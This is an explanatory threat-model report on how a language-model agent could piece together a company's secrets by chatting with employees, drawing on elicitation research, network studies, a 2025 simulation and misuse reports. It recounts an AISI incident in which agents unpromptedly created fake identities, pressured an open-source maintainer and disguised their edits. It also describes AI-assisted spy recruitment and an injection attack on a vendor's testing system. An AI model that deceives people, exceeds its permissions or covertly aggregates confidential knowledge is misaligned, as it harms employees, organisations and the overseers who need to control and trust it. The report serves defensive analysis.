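# How a language-model agent could gather confidential knowledge by chatting with employees

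## Elicitation, tacit knowledge and what counts as confidential

Elicitation is the practice of drawing information out of people through ordinary-seeming conversation, without their noticing what the questioner wants. Spies and commercial rivals did this long before computers, but it was slow because somebody had to meet each person, win some trust and remember the answers. Language models remove much of that work. One model can talk to hundreds of employees of the same organisation, keep every answer and compare them, bringing together restricted knowledge that was spread among different people.

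In an invented example, a company that makes water pumps has decided to switch motor suppliers in March, and only four executives know. The staff have a new chat assistant whose announced job is to write up how each department works. Over a week, it asks five employees one question each. The warehouse planner, explaining a new racking layout, mentions that motor pallets will change size in March. The quality engineer says that endurance runs on a batch of sample motors have filled the test bench. An accounts clerk, going through contracts that end this quarter, says that the motor supplier's contract ends in February and that nobody has asked for renewal papers. The travel coordinator names the town the purchasing team has visited most since autumn, a small one across the border with one large motor factory. A technical writer says that the manual's spare-parts pages need redoing and that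 the motor's new part number has not arrived yet.

None of the five knows about the decision or has broken a rule. Yet anyone who reads their answers together can work out that the company is changing its motor supplier, when it will switch and whom it has chosen. The old supplier would like to know this early, since it could raise its prices on the last orders or delay them.

The assistant in this case is an *agent*, a language model that someone has set up to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing whom to contact and what to ask. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and receives what it learns. *Aggregation* means combining individually harmless facts into something sensitive, as each answer rules out some explanations until few remain. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, distinguishes between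 leaks of training data, weaknesses in the systems people build around models, and malicious use, which includes automated and personalised social engineering. The pump company's loss is closest to malicious use, if the operator meant harm. Unlike in most privacy failures, no database or model held the secret beforehand.

### Elicitation and phishing

Official definitions of elicitation come mostly from people who protect government secrets and research. The SECURE Center, a US body that advises researchers on security, describes it in *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025) as manipulating people into revealing what is not publicly known, such as trade secrets or details of their work. Its list of techniques includes flattery, exploiting someone's expertise, subtle questioning and professional requests. An agent with a documentation job makes professional requests all day, so elicitation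 by such an agent is hard to tell apart from its assigned work.

*Social engineering* is a wider term than elicitation and covers any attempt to get information or access by manipulating people instead of breaking into systems. The *social engineering* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several official definitions. The narrower ones concern tricking someone into revealing something like a password. A broader one includes associating with a person to gain their confidence and trust, and elicitation fits that definition.

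All of these definitions depend on a trick or a deception, but a company can lose confidential knowledge without either. Suppose the pump company's agent truthfully says that it is an AI documenting how departments work, and the operator thinks of selling the supplier news only after reading the notes. Nobody deceived the five employees when they answered, yet the company has lost what it would have lost to a deliberate spy. A defence that looks only for deceit will miss cases like this.

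Phishing is much more familiar than elicitation, and most staff training is about it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classes phishing as a form of social engineering in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy organisation by email or through a malicious website. In a joint guide, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and a centre that serves state and local governments divide phishing into two tactics, obtaining login credentials and installing malicious software. Both require the target to do something specific, such as typing a password or opening a file, whereas in elicitation the target only answers a question, such as one about pallets.

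The usual warning signs are also missing. CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* tells readers to look for odd sender addresses, generic greetings, misleading links, spelling mistakes and unexpected attachments. A polite question on the company's own chat system has none of these. Email filters and multifactor authentication, which CISA also recommends, help stop intruders who rely on bad links or stolen passwords, but the pump company's agent needed neither.

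The boundary is not perfectly clear, because elicitation can also be part of a break-in. In the same guidance, CISA describes an attacker who claims to be a new employee, a repair person or a researcher, pieces together the answers to questions, and then uses what one person said to seem credible to a second person in the organisation. This attacker wants to get into the network, while the pump company's operator wants the answers themselves.

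Aggregation can also come before the conversation. In a March 2025 bulletin, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency cautioned people with security clearances that details which seem harmless individually can be used for elicitation and manipulation once someone has aggregated them. The warning mainly concerned what people post about themselves online (DCSA, 2025). Together with CISA's account, it suggests a loop in which a few collected facts make the next question sound better informed, and the answer adds to the collection.

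### What counts as confidential

Organisations usually attach confidentiality to documents. The pump company would mark its new supply contract as confidential but not the size of a pallet. CISA bases its advice to employees on who is asking, and tells them not to give out information about the organisation, including its structure, unless they are certain of that person's authority to have it. This is close to the *need-to-know* rule, under which people receive only the information their work requires.

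The test is a good one, but it is hard to apply in the pump company for two reasons. First, an employee can confirm that the assistant is a genuine company tool, but cannot easily check who operates it or who else will read its notes, and those are the people whose authority matters. Second, need-to-know is judged one fact at a time. A documentation assistant plausibly has a reason to know the pallet size and which manuals are out of date, but nobody in the company ever decided whether one recipient should have all five facts, because nobody was in a position to hold them all before the agent arrived.

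A workable definition of "confidential" has to include both the facts that an organisation restricts and any conclusion it would restrict, even if someone can draw that conclusion entirely from unrestricted facts. The supplier change is confidential in that sense although none of the five answers is, so asking whether any employee leaked a secret does not help.

### Knowledge that file permissions do not reach

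Companies enforce confidentiality mostly through access controls, which check a person's identity against a list of permissions when they try to open a file. This works well for the contract, but it doesn't protect what an engineer learned by seeing the sample motors on the bench, because there is no such check when someone answers a question. The engineer has to decide what to say alone, in a few seconds, and without a list to consult.

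Much of what employees know comes from experience and has never been written down. This is usually called *tacit knowledge*, a phrase from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009), first published in the 1960s, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example, as Thornton recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others, usually without being able to explain how.

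A chatting agent would pose little threat to tacit knowledge that people cannot put into words, but some tacit knowledge can be described. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone took the trouble, from somatic knowledge, which the body has (balancing on a bicycle), and collective knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he calls relational knowledge tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that another person needs to be told. He adds that relational knowledge can become explicit a bit at a time, and an agent that asks a series of short questions would draw it out in much the same way.

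An earlier paper by Collins gives a finer breakdown, and it helps in judging how far a conversation can get. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five sorts of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact:

- concealed knowledge, which the holder prefers to keep or which journals have no room for;
- mismatched salience, where one person does not realise what the other needs to hear and the other does not know what to ask;
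- ostensive knowledge, which takes pointing, showing or feeling;
- unrecognised knowledge, where people do something important without realising that it is important;
- uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to form a correct sentence in one's own language.

Knowledge that goes unshared because of mismatched salience is the most exposed to an agent, because the only obstacle is that nobody has asked the right question, and an agent can keep asking until it finds one. Concealed knowledge is harder to get when the holder has a reason to keep quiet, but not when they left it out only for lack of space. Ostensive and uncognised knowledge are mostly out of reach of a text conversation.

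Two of Collins's cases show that some tacit knowledge can be passed on in conversation and some cannot. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Everyone who got a working laser had obtained some crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact and discussion, not from written sources alone. Collins now thinks that much of this knowledge was relational, so a patient questioner might have got a lot of it. In the second case, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time after being struck, but for about twenty years no Western laboratory could reproduce the measurement. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then worked for a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed. It succeeded in June 1999, on his next visit, after another week at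 the apparatus. Talking had not been enough, although both groups were skilled and wanted to share what they knew.

In an example of unrecognised knowledge, early builders of the laser copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, since nobody had it. The doubt hardly matters for aggregation, because someone who had collected the lead lengths from every laboratory, along with which lasers worked, might have found a pattern that none of the builders had noticed. The five employees of the pump company are in a similar position, since each holds part of a pattern without knowing that there is one.

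Management writers use "tacit knowledge" more loosely than Polanyi did. Tsoukas argues persuasively in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* that they misunderstand Polanyi's concept by treating it as knowledge that merely awaits conversion into explicit form. But tacit knowledge in this looser sense is the part that an agent can collect. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, which describes a simulation where an agent chats with simulated employees to document what the columns of a company data table mean. Claims about agents and tacit knowledge generally concern this relational kind and do not show that an agent can extract a craftsman's skill.

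### Insiders who mean no harm

CISA defines an *insider* as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes former employees, who keep what they know after the company closes their accounts. CISA defines the insider threat as the danger that an insider will use their access to do harm, "intentionally or unintentionally".

In the pump company, the knowledge comes from insiders who mean no harm. Security researchers have long studied such cases as unintentional insider threats. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*, by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, collects cases in which someone manipulated people who meant no harm into exposing their organisations. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, objects to lumping such people together as careless. Its *Our Approach*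 distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the risk and do not care, from mistaken ones, who make honest errors, and outsmarted ones, whom an adversary caught with a method that training had not yet covered. The five employees are closest to the outsmarted, but even that category fits badly, because each of them could rightly give the same answer to the same question tomorrow.

The agent's operator may work inside the company or outside it, and employees cannot tell which from the questions. The agent fits CISA's definition of an insider awkwardly because it may well have authorised access to the chat system and the staff directory but is not a person. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but does not assess its part in insider incidents more broadly. That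 material would not cover an agent that collects too much while doing its assigned job.

### The threat model

A *threat model* is a structured account of what someone could attack, who would do it and how. Defenders use it to see where they can intervene. It has five parts. The assets are what the organisation wants to protect, which for the pump company means both the supplier change and the contract that records it. The adversary is whoever wants the assets without being entitled to them, normally the operator, using the agent. Access is what the adversary starts with, such as a place on the company chat system or a copy of the organisation chart. The steps are the route from that access to the assets. Defences are whatever blocks a step, makes it harder or alerts someone to it.

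An agent that gathers confidential knowledge by conversation must do four things. It must gain a position in which employees will talk to it, as the pump company's assistant did by being an official tool. It must find the people who hold relevant pieces of the knowledge, when no directory lists who knows what. It must get answers from them, one conversation at a time. Then it or its operator must combine the answers into a conclusion that no employee stated. These steps need not happen in strict order, since one person's answer often points to the next person and a half-finished conclusion suggests a better question. The company can control something different at each step: who may deploy an agent among the staff, how much the agent can see of who works with whom, what employees are willing to tell it, and who may read everything it has collected.

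## Who could run such an agent, and from what position

The pump company's assistant had an easy start, because the company had installed it and staff expected its questions. Someone else who wanted the same knowledge might start with only a networking profile, or with an ordinary employee's login or control of the firm that supplies the assistant. An agent might also start deceiving people without a spy directing it, because deception helps it finish a task. The starting position determines what the agent can reach and what the staff would notice.

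### An outsider posing as a recruiter, analyst or colleague

An outsider usually wants intelligence for a government or an advantage for a rival company, and starts with public information. Professional networking sites show who works where and on what, and anyone can send those people a message. Staff see a job advertisement or an invitation to do paid consulting, typically from a firm they have never heard of.

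Intelligence services already work this way without AI. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned lawmakers that Chinese spies were trying to recruit them through headhunters and cover companies, and were using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale" (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). *Safeguarding our secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) available from the Government of Canada, describes the method. Chinese intelligence officers pose as recruiters, advertise for analysts and rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive access. Applicants write a trial report on a topic such as trade, and then hear that the client needs more privileged information. They receive from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report.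 The agencies also warned people who hold no secrets, because officers can combine unclassified details with more sensitive reporting.

Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received such offers themselves, according to its *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. A firm that claimed to be in Singapore offered $300 for analytical articles. When the conversation moved to WhatsApp, the sender's account showed a Hong Kong number and a different name. Neither ICIJ nor the Five Eyes agencies mention AI. The method mainly requires human time, since somebody has to read the résumés, write convincing English and keep many conversations going.

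Language models have begun to take over that work. *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), a report by OpenAI, describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users wrote in Chinese and ran a supposed news outlet and consultancy. ChatGPT wrote posts and biographies for these fronts and translated messages that seemed designed to draw information out of the recipients. One message offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic policy, and others offered money for classified documents. The users set the aims and supplied the messages. OpenAI could not tell whether they obtained any information.

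OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a second, similar case. Users had ChatGPT draft emails from a consultancy that OpenAI judged to be a front, inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. One user supplied screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile so that the model could tailor the invitation, and another asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied and could not establish whether the emails were sent.

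Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state-backed groups used Google's Gemini model for the same kind of preparation. A North Korean group known for impersonating corporate recruiters used Gemini to profile targets, which included researching technical job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. An Iranian group gave the model a target's biography and asked what persona would get a response. The report also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several turns before anyone sends a malicious file. The method is close to elicitation, although the aim is still a break-in.

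Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) come closer to gathering knowledge by conversation. In one, an operator tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged the operator to be aligned with the Chinese government. The operator spoke no Arabic. Claude compiled profiles from messages in more than 100 WhatsApp groups, rated how approachable the candidates were, drafted messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived. The operator collected the group messages with other software, directed the recruitment and offered payment for reports on the units. Claude refused several requests, including one for covert interrogation.

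In the other case, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had a shared agent pose as a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy their style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. The network analysed almost 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The AI did much of the talking, but people gave it the identity and a committee approved the operation's output. The operation sought political influence, and the contacts were not a company's staff.

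A group can divide conversations between software and people, as in a romance scam that OpenAI described. The scam, very likely run from Cambodia, used a chatbot posing as a receptionist to greet Indonesian men who had clicked on an advertisement. Human scammers later used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men for money. The scammers' records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once, though OpenAI could not verify this. An operator seeking confidential knowledge could divide the work the same way, letting the agent hold the early conversations and stepping in when an employee turned out to know something useful.

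Outsiders can also try to get hired. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats* (2025) describes a job scam linked to North Korea, whose operators used ChatGPT to write false résumés for particular job descriptions, with consistent work histories and references. A person hired this way receives a staff account and can see the company directory. An agent writing from that account would have the standing of a real colleague, although the AI in this case only helped with the applications.

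An AI-assisted approach from outside is therefore plausible today, and it is the best documented of the four positions. It is also the weakest for collecting fragments across a whole company, because the outsider has to overcome a stranger's caution with every new person, and sending the same odd offer to fifty people in one firm is likely to be noticed.

### An employee who sends a sanctioned assistant

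Some people who want restricted knowledge already work for the company. Suppose a sales manager at the pump company has heard a rumour about the motors. The purchasing team would refuse a direct question and remember who asked it. If any employee can give the documentation assistant a task, the manager can ask it to write up purchasing's plans for the coming year. The motive might be curiosity, office politics or a job offer from a competitor. The assistant can reach the whole staff with the company's authority. Colleagues see the usual tool asking a usual sort of question, and may never see the manager's name.

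Several firms sell AI that questions staff for legitimate reasons. Ontora, a start-up, offers to interview every employee about a question the client chooses. Sensay sells interviews for departing employees and turns their answers into a chatbot that the remaining team can consult in Microsoft Teams or Slack. Galorath, which makes cost-estimation software, offers an agent that interviews experts, adapts its questions as it goes and converts the transcripts into structured records. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and they don't establish how many companies use the tools or how well they work.

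Organizations lose a great deal of what Collins calls relational knowledge when people leave. Ontora claims that 80% of operational knowledge is never documented, though that is a sales figure. An interviewer that never gets tired is a sensible way to collect this knowledge, and the agent in the 2025 simulation by Zuin and colleagues had the same kind of job.

As a side effect, employees get used to an agent's questions. Someone who spent half an hour last week explaining the approval process to the company's interviewing agent would have little reason to be surprised when it comes back to ask which suppliers are under review. The vendors' descriptions do not mention telling employees who set the agent's task.

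A stored interview can also reach people the speaker never had in mind. Someone leaving the pump company's purchasing team would talk to the interviewer to help a successor. If the resulting chatbot is open to a wider team, the sales manager can question it months later without the former employee knowing.

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the software company SAP, 2026) proposes a shared memory from which all of a company's agents would draw its rules and procedures. The memory is built from policies, manuals and process models, not from interviews. Each entry holds one rule and a link to its source. The requirements include an owner for each entry and separate permissions to read and change it. These permissions would stop the sales manager from opening an entry that belongs to purchasing, but they have the same gap as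 the need-to-know rule because they are granted one entry at a time.

Misuse from this position requires only an assistant that accepts tasks from any employee and has weak rules about what it may ask or pass on. It takes no technical skill and may not require lying to staff. Where a company has such a tool, this is probably the easiest of the four positions to exploit. AI companies are unlikely to provide public evidence of this misuse, because their investigators look for accounts that break the rules, and a manager's request to an official assistant would look like ordinary business.

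### A vendor or intruder who controls the assistant

If an interviewing assistant runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the transcripts of every client. An honest vendor has contracts and a reputation to protect. A dishonest one could sell what it learns about one client to another, and an intruder in an honest vendor's systems could use the transcripts for espionage or extortion, in both cases without staff seeing any change.

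An intruder who can only read the transcripts gets the answers to whatever the assistant happened to ask. If the intruder can also change the assistant's instructions, they can choose its next questions and could put them to the staff of many companies at once.

Criminals already break into suppliers to reach their customers. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who breached a provider of online business software and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its client organisations. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Similarly, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic connects with state espionage compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest WiFi to reach people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

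Attackers also target AI vendors. In another of Anthropic's cases, a financially motivated group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the credentials it held. The group tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A vendor can also be fraudulent. One group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials.

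In Anthropic's account, these thefts involved stored data and credentials, and no one used a hijacked assistant to interview staff. Stealing an assistant's transcripts would take only the kind of breach that has already happened many times, so that threat is realistic now. Steering the assistant's questions would take a further step and be easier to detect, because staff might notice odd questions.

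### An agent that deceives people on its own

An agent might also start to manipulate people without being told to, even on an honest assignment. If the pump company's assistant has to complete a page on motor suppliers and a purchasing officer will not talk to it, it might falsely tell another employee that the officer has already agreed. Nobody has set out to steal anything, and the agent has only the access that came with its job. The staff see the usual assistant and cannot tell that its claim is untrue.

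The best evidence that agents can behave like this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was running a routine exercise in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

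In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result.

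The agent was seeking approval for code, not confidential knowledge, and the people it targeted were strangers to AISI. But it worked out who could give it what it needed, studied those people and approached one of them under false identities, although no one had instructed it to deceive. An agent seeking confidential knowledge could use the same methods.

AISI cautions that it gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to see the models at their most capable. It also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. This only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not yet know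 how far the agent believed the whole situation was a fictional test.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine of the ten runs. AISI ran that model 43 times, which suggests a rate of about one in five. The rate is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 would do in an office, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

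Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents with their own models only days earlier, and that some commentators wondered whether those were publicity stunts. A publicity stunt is harder to believe of AISI, which has no models to sell. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, also confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms.

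A company assistant would normally have less freedom than AISI's agents and would keep its filters on, so deception this elaborate is less likely there. But the filters that AISI disabled screen for cyberattacks, and they would probably not flag a question about pallet sizes, even one that included a false claim.

### Whether an agent has run the whole chain

None of these cases shows an agent carrying out the whole process against a company's employees, from gaining a position among them to combining their answers. The Syrian operation came closest in purpose, since it sought inside information from people with access, but a human ran the recruitment. The agent posing as an Iranian activist held the conversations itself, but for political ends. AISI's agent chose its own targets but sought something other than inside information from them.

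AI has also done something like the last step, combining fragments, without any conversation. Anthropic describes a China-based user who had Claude work through public sources on a foreign microwave weapon to identify one component and its supplier. The user refined the answer by attaching probabilities to the candidates. This is much like identifying the pump company's choice of motor factory.

In the cyberattacks that Anthropic studied, people still made the important decisions, such as selecting targets and reviewing results. An operator gathering company knowledge would probably also decide which secret to pursue and judge whether the agent's conclusion was right. One person could do this while an agent held hundreds of conversations, so the agent would not need to be fully autonomous to pose a threat.

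The public record could easily miss a case. AI companies see only the use of their own models, and an operator can run an open model on private machines. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. Misuse may be hard to spot even on a company's own platform. Anthropic had trouble identifying a scheme to buy restricted goods for Russian customers because each request looked mundane, and questions about how a department works would look even more innocent. Employees are also unlikely to report an ordinary conversation, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

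## How an agent follows informal ties to the people who know

The pump company's assistant needed only five answers, but it had to ask the right five people. In a company of several hundred, most employees know nothing about any particular secret, and an agent that questions all of them takes longer and gives more people a reason to be suspicious. The organisation chart is only a partial guide because it shows the *formal hierarchy*, the reporting lines between staff and managers. A reader could guess from it that the purchasing team knows about suppliers, but it would not lead them to the warehouse planner, who might have heard about the new pallets while cycling to work with one of the four executives. A working or friendly relationship like theirs, which does not appear on the chart, is an *informal tie*.

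### Why knowledge travels through acquaintances

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) argued that news reaches more people through acquaintances than through close friends. It defined the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how emotionally intense the tie is, how much they confide in each other and what they do for each other. Close friends tend to have friends in common. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably meet, and will probably get on because close friends tend to be alike.

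In network research, a *bridge* is a tie that provides the only route between two people, and therefore between everyone on either side of them. Ana and Ben's friendship is not a bridge, because Carla knows them both and provides a second route. Granovetter concluded that all bridges are weak ties by assuming, for the sake of argument, that Ben and Carla always know each other. In a large network, few ties are the only route between two groups, but a weak tie is often by far the shortest.

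The same reasoning explains why some rumours stall. If everyone tells only their close friends, many people hear the rumour two or three times, and if each retelling is a little less eager than the last, it dies out within a few cliques. A rumour that passes between acquaintances spreads further before it fades. Granovetter's evidence for his premise was reasonable but indirect. He cited an analysis of 651 sociograms, which map who names whom as a friend. In 90% of them, it was rarer than expected by chance for one person to be close to two people who were not connected. He also noted that almost no study had traced the path of a rumour or an innovation from person to person.

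Finding out who knows something is a different problem from getting them to pass it on. Hansen (1999), in *The search-transfer problem*, studied 120 product-development projects in 41 divisions of one company. Weak ties to other divisions helped project teams search for useful knowledge there but made complex knowledge harder to transfer, because that takes a closer relationship. *Knowledge Networks*, a later paper on 120 projects at a large electronics company, found that teams with short network paths to units with related knowledge obtained more of it and finished sooner.

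An agent that has just introduced itself has only very weak ties to everybody. Hansen's findings suggest it should be good at locating knowledge and bad at absorbing anything complicated, such as how to tune a production line. This gives some protection to a company whose secrets are mostly know-how, like the skill behind the sapphire measurement. The pump company is less protected because its secret is a date and a supplier's name, either of which a person can pass on in one sentence to someone they barely know.

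### How many steps it takes to reach someone

Workplace networks are small enough to search quickly. In *How to search a social network*, Adamic and Adar used about three months of email logs from HP Labs, a corporate research laboratory. They left out mass mailings and linked two people if each had sent the other at least six messages. The resulting network had 430 people with a median of ten contacts each, and the shortest route between two people averaged 3.1 links.

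Nobody inside such a network can see the shortest route, so Adamic and Adar simulated passing a message from contact to contact until it reached a chosen target. They compared three rules for choosing the next contact. Choosing the contact closest to the target on the organisation chart took a median of four steps and a mean of five. Choosing the contact whose desk was nearest to the target's took a median of six. Choosing the best-connected contact was slowest, with a median of 16 steps and a mean of 43.

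The chart worked well because people who were close on it emailed each other far more often than people who were not. There were also enough ties between research groups that a message could pass through two people in different groups who happened to correspond, instead of climbing to the top of the hierarchy and back down. So the chart, which many companies show to all staff, is a good guide for a search, even though the search also depends on ties the chart doesn't show.

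The method did much worse with incomplete data. Adamic and Adar tried it on a Stanford social networking site where students listed their own friends, often only a few. Even when they kept only students with at least three listed friends and compared five attributes at once, the search took a median of 20 steps. An outsider using a professional networking site has a similar problem, since the site shows some ties but misses most of the ones that matter at work.

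The HP Labs result overstates how well a real search would work, because every simulated person passed the message on and the search began with the target's name and place on the organizational chart. An agent looking for a secret doesn't know who can tell it.

*The World Might Be Small, but Not for Everyone*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment that Morten Hansen, Joel Podolny and Jasjit Singh ran at a consulting firm with more than 50 offices in 34 countries. The researchers first identified the firm's experts on four topics, such as transfer pricing. None of the experts had a title that showed their expertise. The researchers then asked nearly 100 randomly chosen consultants per topic to name an expert, or failing that a colleague who might know one, and put the same question to each colleague named. Some consultants named an expert at once, but most could only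 name an intermediary, and some of the 381 chains took at least three or four rounds.

New employees, people at the edge of the firm's social network and women (a fifth of the professionals) had longer chains. *The World Is Not Small for Everyone*, the published version of the study, attributes this partly to their poor position in the network and partly to the fact that people tended to begin with colleagues like themselves, so newcomers asked other newcomers. MIT Sloan Management Review adds that people fear appearing ignorant and prefer to ask someone who will not judge them. Newcomers did better when they started with a veteran.

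An agent is new to the company, but it has no peers to turn to and nothing to lose by looking ignorant, so it can ask a veteran first. It can also follow several chains of referrals at once and keep every name it hears. However, the consulting firm's experts were people whom colleagues were supposed to consult, so nobody had a reason to hide them.

### How facts spread in the 2025 simulation

In a 2025 simulation by Zuin and colleagues, a language model takes the role of the searcher, and its task is to document a company data table. They presented the work at a neural-network conference in Rome. They work at two Brazilian universities and at Kunumi, a Brazilian company that funded the research.

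Each run began with an invented company and an invented table of five or twenty columns, on a subject from one of 18 industries such as mining or tourism. A language model wrote the table's true description, covering each column's meaning, data type and examples, and how the columns relate. One employee, the full holder, knew all of this. The paper calls this person "patient zero", after the first case in an epidemic. Before the agent arrived, the program let the knowledge spread from the full holder through the company, treating each column as a separate infection that one colleague could catch from another.

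The spreading took place on what the paper calls the relationship network, which contains every reporting line plus a number of informal ties. The agent could see only the reporting lines. People share a fact less and less readily as time passes, so the rate at which a fact passes between colleagues falls:

β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

Here β₀ is the rate when the fact is new, and γ sets how quickly the rate falls. Zuin and colleagues did not derive the chance that a fact passes between two particular employees, but it can be calculated if β(t) is the chance per unit of time that a fact crosses one tie. The rate then adds up to β₀/γ over all future time, so the chance that the fact never crosses is e^(−β₀/γ), and the chance that it eventually crosses is 1 − e^(−β₀/γ).

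With β₀ and γ both at 0.5, a fact has a 63% chance of crossing one tie. With β₀ at 0.1 and γ still at 0.5, the chance is 18%. A fact that has to cross three ties, with no other route, arrives about 25% of the time in the first case and about 0.6% of the time in the second. Informal ties improve these odds by adding routes and shortening them. In a company that shares little and has no informal ties, nearly everything stays close to the full holder. These percentages come from a reading of the formula. Zuin and colleagues do not report them, and the simulation's results cast some doubt on how the program used γ.

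### How the agent searched

The agent started with the table's name, its column names and the organisation chart. It first contacted a randomly chosen employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, to avoid bothering senior staff. It greeted the employee, asked a question about the table and used the answer to rewrite its description. Then it criticised the draft, giving a score out of ten, reasons for the score and suggestions about what was missing. It had instructions to mark down guesswork. Finally, it decided whether to continue with the same person or move to another, and used the criticism to shape its next question.

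The agent kept a list of people to contact, with junior staff first. When an employee mentioned a colleague who probably knew more, the agent put that colleague at the top. Once it had found someone with partial knowledge, it could follow referrals from person to person without contacting most of the company.

The employees were also language models. Each had a job, a randomly chosen personality type, some of the facts, a list of connections and some idea of what those connections knew. The last item matters a great deal because much of the difficulty in the consulting firm was that people didn't know who knew what, whereas the simulated employees started with some of this knowledge.

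Zuin and colleagues varied the number of employees, hierarchy levels, informal ties and columns, as well as the starting rate of sharing and its decay. They ran each of the 288 combinations three times, for 864 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, played the agent and all the employees.

### What the runs found

The agent's final description mentioned every column in 820 of the 864 runs, or 94.9%. In the other 44, it mentioned about 77% of the columns on average. The table gives averages for most of the settings. A contact is one visit to an employee, so two visits to the same person count as two contacts. The score is the agent's final rating of its own description.

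| Setting | Value | Contacts per run | Runs that reached the full holder | Final score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal ties | 0 | 36.3 | 41% | 6.8 |
| | 2.5 | 19.7 | 26% | 7.7 |
| | 5 | 15.4 | 23% | 7.8 |
| Employees | 20 | 8.7 | 48% | 7.6 |
| | 75 | 26.7 | 28% | 7.6 |
| | 200 | 36.1 | 14% | 7.1 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 2 | 13.8 | 24% | 8.0 |
| | 20 | 28.6 | 33% | 7.2 |
| Starting rate of sharing | 0.1 | 31.6 | 38% | 6.8 |
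| | 0.5 | 16.0 | 22% | 8.1 |
| Decay | 0.5 | 27.8 | 34% | 7.2 |
| | 0.8 | 19.8 | 25% | 7.7 |

Raising informal ties from none to the highest setting cut the number of contacts by more than half, and most of the reduction came from the first step, from 0 to 2.5. More ties also spread the facts more widely, so the agent could collect them from other people and depended less on the full holder. It reached the full holder in 23% of runs instead of 41%.

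The agent needed more contacts in larger companies, but the number grew more slowly than the staff. It made 8.7 contacts in a company of 20 and 36.1 in a company of 200, about four times as many for ten times the staff. The 36.1 contacts covered at most 18% of the larger company's employees. Size therefore protected a company less than one might expect.

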